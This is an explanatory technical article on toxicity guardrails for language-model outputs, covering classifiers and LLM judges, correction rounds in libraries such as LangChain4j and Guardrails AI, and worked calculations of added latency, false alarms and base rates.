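# Toxicity Guardrails on Language-Model Outputs: Classifiers, Correction Rounds and Added Delay

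## What an output guardrail does and why it takes time

An output guardrail is a check outside a language model that determines whether an application may use the model's response. Companies add guardrails to chatbots, writing tools and automated agents because a language model can produce abusive, hateful or threatening text even after its developer has trained it not to. Many guardrails use an output classifier, a model trained to label or score a response for harm. Others use an LLM judge, a general language model that the operator prompts to decide whether a response breaks a rule.

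Either kind takes time to run. A check on a complete response also cannot begin until the model has finished generating it, and if the response fails, the application may call the model again. The user's wait therefore depends on how fast the check runs, how often it flags something, and what the operator does when it does.

### From prompt to delivery

Suppose a customer types a question into a company's chatbot. The application combines the question with its own instructions and the earlier conversation, and sends the result to the model as a prompt. AWS's *How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works* describes what happens next on Bedrock, the Amazon cloud service that rents out language models. Bedrock first checks the prompt against the operator's configured policies, in parallel to save time. If the prompt breaks one of them, the customer receives a message that the operator wrote in advance.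 Otherwise, Bedrock evaluates the model's response. It returns the response unchanged if it passes, and replaces or masks it if it fails.

Other services leave the decision to the application. OpenAI can return harm scores for the prompt and the response along with the response itself, and advises developers to review the scores before showing the text to anyone. It describes the scores as signals for the developer's own policy and warns against treating them as automatic blocking decisions. For example, a refusal can trigger a flag if it discusses the harmful thing the user asked for. Scoring can also fail and return an error, and the developer must then choose between delivering an unchecked response and delivering nothing.

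Output guardrails check the response itself because the prompt is an unreliable guide to it. Writer, a company that sells AI software to businesses, warns its customers that a model can generate text that violates their policies even when the user's input is clean. Google similarly advises developers that input filters often target deliberate attacks, while output filters catch harmful text that nobody intended to produce. Checking only the prompt would be simpler, and the check could run while the model was still working, but it can miss such text.

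Conversely, a suspicious prompt can get a safe answer. In *Safe Responses Matter*, Li and Zhan (2026) studied models that accept images as well as text. They sorted responses to harmful prompts into refusals, warnings that mention laws or risks, and answers that do real harm. A guardrail that checks only the prompt blocks all three. Li and Zhan also tested several prompt-side guardrails on one such model, LLaVA 1.6, using benign questions that sound dangerous. The guardrails substantially increased the share of questions that went unanswered. The experiment covered only one model, and Li and Zhan used it to motivate their own guardrail, but the same reasoning applies to text-only chatbots.

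### What can follow a flag

The simplest action a guardrail can take is to block the response and show the user a canned reply, usually a short apology. A milder option is masking, which replaces only the offending part with a placeholder. According to AWS's *Options for handling harmful content detected by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*, masking is available only for sensitive information such as names and email addresses, so an operator on that service cannot use it to remove an insult and keep the rest of the answer. AWS also offers a mode that logs detections without acting on them, which operators can use to find mistakes before the guardrail starts blocking customers' answers.

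An operator who wants to give the user a proper answer needs a correction round, meaning one new attempt after a flag, normally followed by a new check. LangChain4j's *Guardrails*, the documentation of a Java library for building applications on language models, covers the main variants:

- A retry generates again from the same prompt. It can succeed because models usually choose their words partly at random, so a second response may differ from the first.
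- A reprompt generates again with an added instruction, such as a request to answer without insults.
- A rewrite edits the flagged text. Masking is a rewrite by simple substitution and takes very little time, but a rewrite by a language model requires another generation.

In LangChain4j, a response that passes after a retry or reprompt must go through the entire chain of guardrails again. One correction round can therefore require a second generation and a second run of every check. Software normally caps the number of rounds.

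### What counts as toxic

Toxicity here means abusive, hateful, threatening or otherwise harmful content. The exact definition depends on the policy or scoring tool in use. Some tools give text a graded score for overall toxicity, while others sort it into harm categories.

The best-known graded score comes from the Perspective API. Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, launched this free service in 2017 to help publishers moderate readers' comments. Jigsaw's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines toxicity as a "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable comment" likely to drive someone out of a discussion. The service scores toxicity from 0 to 1 and can also score attributes such as insult, profanity, threat and identity attack.

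OpenAI's moderation model covers 13 categories, with a yes-or-no flag and a score for each, and none of them is called toxicity. Its hate category applies to groups defined by characteristics such as race, religion or disability, so hateful remarks about other groups, such as chess players, count as harassment. Another category covers advice on committing crimes. Google Cloud's *Moderate text* has a "toxic" label alongside insult, profanity and several others. AWS's *GuardrailContentFilter* has six filter types, including insults, hate and misconduct, and reports its confidence in words, from "none" to "high".

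These differences change which responses a guardrail stops. A polite explanation of how to shoplift fits OpenAI's category for illicit advice but falls outside Jigsaw's definition, because it is neither rude nor disrespectful. A friendly answer full of swear words could score high on Perspective's profanity attribute, but OpenAI's list has no category for profanity. Two operators who each report stopping 90% of toxic responses may therefore have stopped quite different kinds of responses.

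A classifier's accuracy also varies between categories on the same list. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) reports, for each category, the area under the precision-recall curve, which reaches 1 when a classifier ranks every harmful text above every harmless one. The model scored 0.950 for sexual content and 0.637 for threatening harassment. Part of that gap may come from the test data, because this measure tends to be lower for categories that are rare in the test set.

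In *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) found 241 papers that use or study Perspective, including 61 that used it to evaluate language models. They argue that its score has no stable meaning. Jigsaw normalised the scores against a dataset in which half the texts were toxic, a mixture unlike real traffic, so a score of 0.8 does not mean that four in five readers would object or that the text is especially severe. Researchers classify texts by picking a cut-off such as 0.7, often without reporting it. Perspective also scored only the first 501 characters of each text, a serious limit for chatbot responses of several paragraphs.

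Jigsaw retrained its Perspective model over the years without publishing version numbers. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of text openings widely used to test whether models produce toxic continuations, about 10,000 prompts moved from toxic to non-toxic and 232 moved the other way. Hartmann and colleagues report that the number of toxic prompts fell by 49%, although the texts had not changed. Perspective scores from different years are therefore hard to compare, but a comparison within one experiment can still be informative if the researchers scored everything with the same version.

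Perspective is still running in December 2026, but only until December 31, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Jigsaw stopped accepting new usage requests in February and is not offering users direct help with moving to another tool. Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective scores for 5.9 million text snippets from 77 datasets, which can serve as a reference for old results but cannot be used to score new responses. The replacements can change too, because OpenAI plans to keep upgrading its moderation model and warns that policies built on its scores may need recalibration.

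### Threshold, recall and false alarms

A threshold is the score above which the guardrail flags a response. It affects both recall, the share of toxic responses flagged, and the false-alarm rate, the share of acceptable responses flagged. The table uses invented numbers for 1,000 responses, of which 50 are toxic.

| Responses | Number | Flagged at threshold 0.7 | Flagged at threshold 0.5 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
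| Toxic | 50 | 40 | 45 |
| Acceptable | 950 | 19 | 95 |
| All | 1,000 | 59 | 140 |

At a threshold of 0.7, recall is 40 out of 50, or 80%, and the false-alarm rate is 19 out of 950, or 2%. Lowering the threshold to 0.5 raises recall to 90% and the false-alarm rate to 10%. The guardrail then catches five more toxic responses but wrongly flags 76 more acceptable ones, which it blocks or sends through a needless correction round.

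The share of flags that are mistaken depends on how common toxic text is, as well as on the two rates. If only 5 of the 1,000 responses were toxic, a check with 80% recall and a 2% false-alarm rate would flag 4 toxic responses and about 20 acceptable ones, so roughly five flags in six would be mistaken. False alarms may also affect some users more than others. Hartmann and colleagues recount that in Jigsaw's early tests, Perspective gave high toxicity scores to harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man".

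### Three ways to measure the wait

Latency is the time from sending a request to receiving the response, or a stated part of that time. *Benchmarking Terminology for Large Language Model Serving* (Gaikwad, 2026) proposes definitions for the main variants. It is an Internet-Draft, which is a working document, not a standard. End-to-end latency is the time until the complete response arrives. Time to first token is the time until the first token, a word or part of a word, appears. The two are equal when the whole response arrives at once, but they can differ by many seconds when the service streams the response, showing the text as the model generates it.

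According to Gaikwad, input filters add to the time to first token and output filters add to end-to-end latency. An output filter also delays the first token the user sees if the operator holds the text back until the check has passed. Suppose the first token would arrive after 0.5 seconds, the rest of the response takes another 12 seconds, and checking the finished text takes 0.2 seconds. The check raises end-to-end latency by less than 2%, from 12.5 to 12.7 seconds, but if the text is held back, the user waits 12.7 seconds to start reading instead of 0.5.

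Tail latency is the delay of the slowest requests, given as a percentile such as P99, the time within which 99% of requests finish. Correction rounds tend to increase it. With the 0.7 threshold in the table, about 6% of responses would go back for a second attempt. The median customer's only added delay would be the check, while the P99 figure would probably include the time for two generations. Gaikwad recommends at least 1,000 measurements for a usable P99, since a smaller sample contains too few slow requests.

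The measured delay also depends on where the tester starts and stops the clock. Timing only the model engine leaves out safety filtering and the network, both of which a customer waits for. NVIDIA's *Metrics* documentation cautions that measuring tools vary and that results are comparable only when their definitions match. The direct way to measure a guardrail's delay is to run the same requests with the guardrail on and off.

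### Delay and computing cost

A check can use computing power without making anyone wait. OpenAI's *Guardrails*, part of the documentation for its agent-building software, describes how developers can run an input check at the same time as the model. If the check finishes first and finds no problem, the customer notices no delay, though the operator still pays for the check. If it finds a problem, the model may already have generated text that the operator must pay for and discard. Running the check first avoids that waste but adds the check's full duration to the wait. OpenAI recommends checking first when starting the main agent would be too costly or risky, and running both at once when speed matters more.

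A check on a finished response cannot start until the model has generated the text. Several output checks can run at the same time, so that the customer waits only for the slowest, but the operator pays for all of them. A check that only writes to a log can run after the response is delivered, so it adds no delay. Operators can also save computation with a cascade, in which a lightweight check examines all traffic and passes only suspicious cases to a more demanding one.

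When an Amazon Bedrock guardrail blocks a prompt, AWS charges the operator only for evaluating that prompt. When it blocks a response, AWS also charges for generating and evaluating the response, even though the customer never sees it. OpenAI's separate moderation service is free, but the customer still waits longer if the application waits for its result.

### Kinds of evidence

Evidence about these checks comes from software documentation, which records what operators can configure, from calculations of how delays accumulate, and from experiments and company reports on live services. Some experiments are benchmarks that test classifiers on labelled text. Others examine checks on streamed responses, repeated correction, and multi-agent workflows, in which several model-based agents pass work to one another before a final output. A benchmark may time a classifier alone on a dedicated graphics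 processor, whereas a live service may time everything from request to response. A figure is therefore useful only if readers know what the tester timed or counted, on what hardware and on what text.

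## What guardrail software is documented to do

Several software libraries can check a response, request another and check again. Their documentation describes which checks a developer can add, how the software runs them, and how many new attempts it makes by default. This is good evidence of what the software permits, but it includes no figures on which settings operators choose for live services or how often a second response is less toxic than the first.

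The LangChain4j documentation describes in unusual detail how several output guardrails work together. The developers still label the feature experimental, so the behaviour described here, current in December 2026, may change.

### A chain of checks, step by step

In LangChain4j, a developer writes each guardrail as a piece of code that ideally checks one thing, and lists the guardrails in the order they should run. They run after the model has produced its response and completed any tool calls, in which it uses other software to do things such as look up an order or send an email, so blocking the response does not recall an email that has already been sent.

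Each guardrail returns an outcome, and "success" passes the text to the next guardrail. "Failure" marks the response as unacceptable but lets the remaining guardrails run, so that the developer gets a full list of problems. "Fatal" stops the chain immediately. Failure and fatal outcomes both lead to an exception, an error that the application's code has to handle. A guardrail can also trigger a retry or a reprompt, which stops the chain and calls the model again.

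Suppose a shop's chatbot has three output guardrails: a word filter, a toxicity classifier and a masker that replaces phone numbers with a placeholder. A customer complains about a late parcel, and the model's reply contains an insult that is not on the word filter's list.

1. The word filter finds nothing and passes the response on.
2. The classifier flags the insult and asks for a reprompt with the instruction "Answer politely". The chain stops, so the masker does not run.
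3. LangChain4j adds the instruction to the customer's message and calls the model again.
4. The new response starts at the word filter, although it was the classifier that objected, and then goes to the classifier and the masker.
5. If it passes, the customer receives it with any phone numbers masked.

According to LangChain4j's *Class OutputGuardrailExecutor*, the second response has to pass every guardrail, including any that the first response passed, because it may have a fault that the first one lacked.

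When LangChain4j retries or reprompts, it resends the original conversation together with the rejected response, so even on a plain retry the model's input includes the toxic content. This could make the model less or more likely to repeat that content, and the documentation includes no measurements of this effect. LangChain4j's *Interface OutputGuardrail* also describes an option to delete a rejected response from the chat's memory so that it does not affect later turns. This option is for the "failure" and "fatal" outcomes, which do not trigger a new attempt.

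LangChain4j's ready-made moderation guardrail sends the user's messages to a moderation model and checks only input. The library also has two ready-made output guardrails. One extracts structured data, and the other sends yes-or-no questions about the response to a decision model. A developer could use the second to ask whether the response insults the reader. If the answer is yes, the guardrail by default blocks the response without a correction round, but the developer can configure it to reprompt instead.

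### Why a rewrite rules out a retry

When a guardrail rewrites the text, every later guardrail checks the new version. A later guardrail can approve that version, which leaves it unchanged, or rewrite it again, which replaces it. The customer therefore receives masked text wherever the phone-number masker is in the chain.

Once any guardrail has rewritten the response, LangChain4j forbids later guardrails from requesting a retry or reprompt, and throws an exception if one tries. The developers explain that the model would have to produce a new response for text that a guardrail had already changed. A problem found in the rewritten text may not exist in what the model wrote.

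If the masker came first in the shop chatbot's chain, the classifier could still request a polite version of an insulting reply that had no phone number. But if an insulting reply also contained a phone number, the masker would rewrite it, the classifier's request would then cause an exception, and the customer would get no corrected reply.

The ready-made guardrail for structured data, which extracts JSON (a format that other programs can read), can also prevent later guardrails from reprompting. This happens when the model wraps the JSON in a friendly sentence, because extracting the JSON then counts as a rewrite. Later guardrails can still reprompt if the model returns clean JSON, since the guardrail leaves that text unchanged.

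A developer who wants corrections should therefore put the guardrails that may request them before the ones that rewrite. The drawback is that the earlier guardrails don't check the rewritten text. This matters more when a language model rewrites the text to soften insults than when the rewrite only replaces a phone number with a placeholder, because the model's new text could itself be toxic. Another toxicity check can follow the model's rewrite, but it can only approve, block or rewrite the text.

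### The order of checks

The LangChain4j documentation recommends placing guardrails that catch the most failures early in the chain, and those that rarely catch any, or that are slow or costly, near the end. These recommendations conflict when the slowest or most costly check, such as an LLM judge, also catches the most failures.

The order of the guardrails can save work only when a response fails a check. A response that passes every check goes through all of them in any order, so moving the LLM judge to the end does not shorten the wait for an ordinary polite answer. Ordering also saves no work when an early guardrail returns the plain "failure" outcome, because the remaining guardrails still run.

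Makers of other guardrail software favour a similar order. Flowable, which sells software for automating business processes, ranks its guardrails from lightweight to advanced. Simple rules such as length limits and lists of banned words come first because they need no call outside the application. External moderation services follow, then custom code, and finally an agent that uses a language model to judge the text. The developers of Guardrails AI, a Python library, likewise describe running lightweight checks first and stopping early if they fail. In NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails, a toolkit for building such checks, the built-in check on a model's output makes a separate call to a language model, so it belongs near the end of a chain ordered this way.

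When a LangChain4j chain runs a word filter before a slower classifier, every response that passes the filter goes on to the classifier. A cascade would send on only the responses that the first check flags as suspicious. This would spare ordinary responses the delay, but toxic text that the first check misses would reach the user. A LangChain4j developer who wants a cascade could write one guardrail that contains both checks and decides when to run the second.

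NVIDIA's *Parallel Execution of Input and Output Rails* ("rails" is NVIDIA's word for guardrails) recommends running independent checks at the same time in services where delay matters to users. Parallel execution may not help with checks limited by processor speed, and it can even slow them down. NVIDIA also warns that input checks that change the text can give wrong results in parallel, because the result depends on timing. A toxicity classifier and a check for leaked passwords could safely run in parallel, as long as each only approves or rejects the text.

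### Before, during and after the model call

Writer's guardrail system lets operators run checks at three points. A pre-call check examines the user's input before the model starts. A during-call check examines the same input while the model is working. A post-call check examines the model's output.

A "during-call" check examines only the input, while the model is generating its response. The name could lead an operator to think that it also checks the response. The system releases the response when both the model and the check have finished, so the user waits for whichever is slower. If the model takes four seconds and the check half a second, the user waits about four seconds, compared with four and a half for a pre-call or post-call check.

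Only the post-call mode can catch toxic text in the response itself. When an application streams its responses and delay matters, Writer suggests favouring during-call input checks over post-call output checks where possible. Using only input checks reduces delay but leaves the output unchecked. For fuller protection, Writer recommends combining input and output checks.

Guardrails also differ in how much of the conversation they evaluate. In chat applications built with Writer's no-code tools, they evaluate only the last message. If a user asks whether people from some country are stupid and the model replies "Yes, all of them", a check limited to the reply could easily miss the problem, because the reply is hateful only in light of the question. LangChain4j's interface lets developers choose whether a guardrail examines the response alone or together with its conversation.

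LiteLLM, software that passes requests to models from many providers, also has a log-only mode. In this mode, the scan runs after the call has finished, so it cannot protect the user who received the response.

### One toxic sentence, seven failure actions

Guardrails AI calls each check a validator, and developers choose for each one what happens when an output fails it. Guardrails AI's *Validator OnFail Actions* illustrates the choices with the model output "damn you!". The deliberately crude validator in the example searches for two swear words and, if it finds either, offers a corrected version with the words deleted.

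| Failure action | What happens to "damn you!" | Does the library call the model again? |
|---|---|---|
| No action | The application receives it unchanged, and the library logs the failure | No |
| Exception | The library raises an error for the application to handle | No |
| Reask | The library tells the model what was wrong and requests a new answer | Yes |
| Fix | The application receives "you!" | No |
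| Filter | The application receives an empty response | No |
| Refrain | The application receives nothing | No |
| Fix, then reask | The library deletes the swear word, checks "you!" and returns it | Only if the fixed text fails |

Reask corresponds to a reprompt, and fix corresponds to a rewrite. Filter and refrain look alike here because the response is a single piece of text. Filter is meant for structured data, where it removes only the part that failed. If a model fills in a product listing with a name, a price and an abusive description, filter removes only the description, whereas refrain withholds the whole listing.

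The fixed text passes the check but is useless to the customer. Fixing and then reasking gives the same result in this example, because the library reasks only if the fixed text fails, and "you!" contains neither of the forbidden words. Many toxic responses would be even harder to repair this way, because a sentence can be contemptuous without containing any word that a program could delete. Guardrails AI also notes that not every validator offers a fix, though its detector of personal information can return an anonymised version of the text.

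A reask depends on a useful error message. According to the documentation, the model receives a message that "damn you!" contains forbidden words. But the sample code, as printed, deletes the swear word before composing the message, so the model would be told that " you!" contains toxic language. It would still receive the list of forbidden words and might well produce a polite answer. But a developer who copies the pattern into a validator with a vaguer message could use up a correction round on a meaningless instruction.

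Guardrails AI's *Error and Remediation* says reasks and fixes are useful for simple applications but recommends switching to exceptions as applications become more complex. With an exception, the application's own code can respond differently depending on which validator failed. For example, a bank's chatbot might request a new answer after a mild insult but pass the conversation to an employee after a threat. Of the seven actions in the table, only raising an exception and taking no action work with streamed responses.

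Google Cloud's software for building agents has a setting with similar choices. When a guardrail fires, the application can give a fixed reply, hand the conversation to another agent, or generate a new reply from the developer's instructions.

### How many corrections the defaults allow

When the library runs the correction loop, a setting limits the number of rounds, but a developer whose application handles exceptions itself can allow any number of new attempts. The default limits are low, though they are not all counts of the same thing.

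| Software | Setting | Default | What the number counts | Corrections allowed by default |
|---|---|---:|---|---|
| LangChain4j | maxRetries | 2 | Checks of a response, including the first | 1 |
| Quarkus LangChain4j | max-retries | 3 | "Retries", with no mention of the first check | 3, or 2 if the first check counts |
| Guardrails AI, when it calls the model | num_reasks | 1 | New requests to the model | 1 |

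LangChain4j's setting limits how many times the guardrails may validate a response, including the first validation, so the default of 2 allows one correction. Setting it to 1 or 0 disables corrections, and setting it to 10, as some of the code samples do, permits nine. The library's chat models have a setting with the same name that counts only the retries after the first call. A January 2026 version of LangChain4j's *Annotation Interface OutputGuardrails* described the guardrail setting as the maximum number of retries to perform, with a default of 2, so a developer who relied on that page would have expected two corrections.

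The limit on corrections can also change without the developer noticing. LangChain4j lets developers attach guardrails to a group of functions or to a single function, and a function's own settings entirely replace the group's. If the group's limit is 10 and a developer gives one function its own guardrails without repeating the limit, that function uses the default of one correction.

LangChain4j's guardrails began in Quarkus LangChain4j, an extension of the Java application framework Quarkus. The extension's current configuration reference (November 2026) lists a default of 3 for the "maximum number of retries for the guardrail", and a value of 0 turns retries off. The default was also 3 in September 2025. Taken literally, the wording allows three corrections after the first response, which would mean up to four generations.

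That reading may be wrong because the guardrail code has changed. Quarkus LangChain4j's *Interface OutputGuardrail*, which also gives a default of 3 retries, belongs to an older implementation that the developers had marked for removal by version 1.2.0.CR1. In the summer of 2025, the developer edeandrea (2025) proposed using LangChain4j's guardrail code instead. By version 1.2.2, Quarkus LangChain4j's *Package io.quarkiverse.langchain4j.guardrails* listed only a few helpers for streamed responses. If Quarkus LangChain4j now passes its default of 3 to LangChain4j's counter, which includes the first check, the default allows two corrections. The configuration reference leaves this unclear, but a developer can find out by counting the model calls in a test.

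It would be wise to test the retry limit, because the software may not behave as documented. In LangChain4j, edeandrea found a bug that could double the configured number of retries or reprompts on streamed responses. The fix was to move the line of code that advanced the counter.

In Guardrails AI, the default number of reasks depends on whether the library or the application calls the model. Guardrails AI's *Guards* lists a num_reasks default of 1 when the library makes the call, and a blank default when the application generates the text and passes it to the library for checking. Guardrails AI's *The Guard* shows that the library can still reask in the second case if the developer names a model and sets the number of reasks. Otherwise, the library can only check the text and apply an action that needs no model.

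LangChain4j and Guardrails AI both default to a single correction, at least when the library makes the model call. This does not establish how many operators keep that default. Changing it takes one line of code, and an operator who follows Guardrails AI's advice to use exceptions may bypass the setting altogether.

### When the rounds run out

If the last permitted response still fails, LangChain4j throws an exception, and the user sees no response unless the application's code supplies one. If the developer has not handled this case, the user will probably see an error, which is unhelpful but does not expose them to the flagged text.

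After the last reask fails, Guardrails AI returns the model's raw output, the "validated" output, and a marker showing whether validation passed. If the marker is false, the "validated" output may be invalid, so an application that displays it without checking the marker could show the customer a response that the guardrail rejected. The developer therefore needs to check the marker and choose a fallback, such as a fixed apology.

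Writer's system has no correction rounds. After a violation, it halts the request and returns an error that names the guardrail and the type of violation. The agent's developer is responsible for giving the user a sensible message. When the problem is personal information, Writer suggests asking users to remove it and try again. That advice suits a blocked prompt, but a user whose polite question produced an abusive answer has nothing to remove. Sending the same question again might still produce a better answer.

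### When a model or checking service fails

A guardrail can also fail to return a result, for example when the classifier's server is offline or an LLM judge takes too long to answer. This differs from detecting a toxic response, because nobody knows whether the text is acceptable, and asking the model for another response does not fix the check.

According to its documentation, Guardrails AI automatically retries a call to the main model that fails because of a lost connection, a timeout or too many requests. The waits between attempts grow to a maximum of 60 seconds. These retries are not correction rounds, because the failed call produced no usable response to correct, but they can also lengthen the user's wait.

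Guardrails AI's documents conflict on whether those retries still happen. An account of the library's validation loop, written for versions 0.4 and 0.5, says that from version 0.4.5 the library retried failed calls only for an old version of OpenAI's software, and that version 0.5.0 dropped support for that old version. The errors listed in *Error and Remediation* have names from OpenAI's software, so the list is probably out of date. Operators therefore cannot count on the library to retry after a timeout. Neither document says what happens if a validator cannot reach the service that scores the text.

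LangChain4j lets the developer decide, in the guardrail's code, what happens when the classifier fails. A guardrail that catches a classifier timeout can return "fatal" with the underlying error, which blocks the response and reports the reason. It could instead return "success", which keeps the chatbot running but sends users unchecked text for as long as the classifier is offline. Returning "retry" would be a poor choice because it would discard a response that is probably harmless, generate another, and send that to a classifier that may still be offline.

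## How checks and corrections add up

Software documentation lists the settings for checks and corrections but not the delay they cause. An operator can estimate that delay with a short formula. The worked examples below use illustrative inputs, not measurements.

### The average wait and the worst wait

G is the time the model needs for the first response, C is the time for one check, and R is the time to produce a corrected response by retry, reprompt or rewrite. K is the maximum number of correction rounds. The check flags the first response with probability f₀. If it has flagged every earlier version, it flags the i-th correction with probability fᵢ.

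Every request takes at least G + C. Each correction adds R + C, but only for the requests that get that far. A share f₀ of requests reach the first correction, f₀ × f₁ reach the second, and so on. The expected time is therefore

G + C + Σₖ₌₁ᴷ (f₀ × f₁ × … × fₖ₋₁) × (R + C)

Viola and Jones (2004), in *Robust Real-Time Face Detection*, used a formula of the same form to count the work done by a chain of image filters, each examining only what the earlier ones let through.

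Suppose generation and correction each take 2 seconds and the operator allows three rounds. The check flags 1% of first responses and 30% of each later attempt. The later rate is much higher because a prompt that has produced one flagged response is more likely than most to produce another. The table compares a classifier that takes 0.05 seconds with an LLM judge that takes 0.6 seconds.

| Corrections needed | Share of requests | Total time with classifier | Total time with judge |
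|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 99% | 2.05 s | 2.6 s |
| One | 0.7% | 4.1 s | 5.2 s |
| Two | 0.21% | 6.15 s | 7.8 s |
| Three | 0.09% | 8.2 s | 10.4 s |
| Mean | | 2.08 s | 2.64 s |

Without a guardrail, every request would take 2 seconds. The judge adds 0.64 seconds on average, and 0.6 of that comes from the check that every response goes through. Corrections add less than 0.04 seconds to the mean, so an operator who wants to reduce the average wait should look for a faster check before trying to reduce the number of flags. Corrections matter more for the slowest requests. A request that needs two corrections takes 5.8 seconds longer than an unguarded one, and 4 of those seconds are spent regenerating text.

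The usual summary figures can hide these slow requests. In this example, exactly 99% of requests need no correction, so the P99 with the classifier is 2.05 seconds, while the P99.9 is 6.15 seconds. If the check flagged 2% of first responses instead of 1%, the P99 would double to 4.1 seconds, but the mean would rise by only 0.03 seconds.

LangChain4j allows one correction by default, as does Guardrails AI when it calls the model. That limit would cut the worst case with the classifier to 4.1 seconds, but 0.3% of requests would end without an acceptable response, compared with 0.027% if three corrections were allowed.

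In practice, the time a check takes varies from call to call and from one guard to another. In *Persona Guardrail* (2026), the median call to a guard model on a single accelerator took 19 to 25 milliseconds, but one call in ten took longer than about 60 milliseconds, before any network delay. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) reports 68 milliseconds for a guard that returns only a label and about 10 seconds for one that writes out its reasoning first. With a 10-second check, every user in the example would wait at least 12 seconds instead of 2.

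The 30% figure may also be an average over different kinds of prompts. Suppose that, after a first flag, three quarters of the prompts have a 10% chance of another flag on each attempt and the rest have a 90% chance. The check still flags 30% of first corrections. But most of the easy prompts then drop out, so it flags about 70% of second corrections and 87% of third ones. About 18% of the requests that needed correction fail all three rounds, compared with 2.7% if every prompt had the same 30% chance. The mean time is still about 2.08 seconds, so an operator who watched only the mean would miss the extra failures.

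*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) reports this pattern in mathematics problems. Llama-3-8B-Instruct's average success rate was 27% per attempt. If all the problems had been equally hard, it would have had a 96% chance of at least one correct answer in ten attempts. The chance calculated from its success rate on each problem was 61%, because it almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems.

### Several checks on one response

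If checks of 20, 50 and 600 milliseconds run in series, their times add up to 670 milliseconds. If they run in parallel, they take 600 milliseconds, as long as the slowest check. The saving is small because one check accounts for most of the time. Eleven checks of 50 milliseconds each would take 550 milliseconds in series but only 50 in parallel.

These parallel times assume that the checks don't compete for the same processor.

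Adding checks also makes it more likely that at least one will be slow. By definition, each check exceeds its own P99 on 1% of responses. If eleven checks are slow independently of each other, all of them stay within their P99 on 0.99¹¹, or about 89.5%, of responses, and at least one exceeds it on the other 10.5%. If the checks run in parallel, the user waits for the slowest one. To keep the whole group within a time limit on 99% of responses, each check would have to meet that limit on about 99.91% of them.

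Checks that share a processor or a network connection tend to be slow at the same time. In the extreme case, all eleven are slow on the same 1% of responses, and users notice no slowdown on the other 99%. For that 1%, the wait would be much longer if the checks ran in series than in parallel, because the eleven slow checks would run one after another.

False alarms combine in the same way if a response has to pass every check. Eleven independent checks that each flag 1% of acceptable responses will together flag about 10.5% of them. The combined rate would be 1% if all the checks flagged the same acceptable responses, and 11% if no two checks flagged the same one.

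An operator can limit the combined false-alarm rate by making each check less ready to flag an output. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, describes two standard corrections for detectors that run side by side. The Šidák correction works when the detectors are independent. The Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted combined rate by the number of detectors, works however their mistakes are related. To hold eleven checks to a combined false-alarm rate of 1%, either method would require a rate of about 0.09% for each check.

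Raising the thresholds this far reduces recall. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) tested pairs of monitors that examine users' requests. One pair, WildGuard and gpt-oss-safeguard, flagged 1.8% of harmless requests when each monitor had a false-alarm rate of 1%, close to the 2% expected if their mistakes were independent. The pair missed 108 of the 344 requests it should have caught. When the researchers raised both thresholds to bring the combined false-alarm rate down to 1%, the pair missed 163.

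Other safeguards' mistakes overlap more. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, tested seven safeguards on Vicuna-7B with 100 harmless prompts, first one at a time and then all together. In the individual tests, 60% of the prompts were refused with at least one safeguard. That figure would have been 81% if the mistakes were independent and 39% if they overlapped completely. Part of the overlap came from the model itself, which refused 8% of the prompts with no safeguard.

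With all seven safeguards in place, the system refused 83% of the harmless prompts, including 23 prompts that it had not refused with any single safeguard. Two of the safeguards changed the prompt or the model's instructions, so the model produced different responses when they were used together. Output checks that only approve or reject text don't interact in this way, so their combined rejection rate is the share of responses that at least one of them flags. A guardrail that rewrites text changes what the next check examines, so an operator who uses one should measure the complete system. The 83% figure is a poor guide to refusal rates in ordinary traffic, because the researchers' harmless prompts were counterparts of harmful ones.

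### When most flags are mistaken

Suppose 0.1% of responses are toxic and the check has 90% recall and a 1% false-alarm rate. Among 100,000 responses, 100 are toxic and the check flags 90 of them. It also flags 999 of the 99,900 acceptable ones, so only 90 of the 1,089 flags, or about 8%, are correct. This check flags about 1% of all responses, the same share as in the timing example, so most of the corrections in that example could easily be unnecessary.

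Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, analyzed the same problem in software that detects break-ins to computer systems. He assumed that 20 of a million daily log entries came from intruders. Even a detector that caught all of them would need a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be right. He concluded that false alarms, more than missed intrusions, limit how useful such a detector can be. Likewise, in the toxicity example, raising recall from 90% to 100% would increase the share of correct flags only from 8% to 9%, but cutting the false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% would increase it to 47%.

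The next table varies the toxic share while keeping recall at 90% and the false-alarm rate at 1%.

| Toxic share of responses | Toxic responses flagged, per 100,000 | Acceptable responses flagged, per 100,000 | Share of flags that are right |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.1% | 90 | 999 | 8% |
| 0.6% | 540 | 994 | 35% |
| 1% | 900 | 990 | 48% |
| 3% | 2,700 | 970 | 74% |

The 0.6% row corresponds to a measurement in *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior* (2026), which found that 0.6% of the OLMo model's responses to a sample of RealToxicityPrompts were toxic. In *ShareChat* (2025), a collection of chatbot conversations that users shared publicly, 3.0% to 5.8% of conversations contain toxic model responses, depending on the detector. The share of responses that are toxic may be much lower, because a conversation can contain many responses. The detectors also make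 mistakes. If only 0.1% of responses were toxic, the check in this example would still flag 1.1%, and an operator who counted every flagged response as toxic would overestimate the toxicity rate elevenfold.

Operators therefore rarely know the true share. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026), which applies the same arithmetic to defences against impersonation, recommends reporting the share of alarms that are correct across a range of plausible base rates. It also suggests concentrating checks where attacks are more common or more harmful, such as before a large bank transfer.

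A needless correction makes the user wait and can make a good response worse. In *Detection Is Not Enough* (2026), a detector flagged 540 of a model's answers to 1,319 mathematics questions, of which 473 were wrong and 67 were right. Replacing every flagged answer with a retry corrected 58 of the wrong answers but made 50 of the right ones wrong, for a net gain of only eight correct answers.

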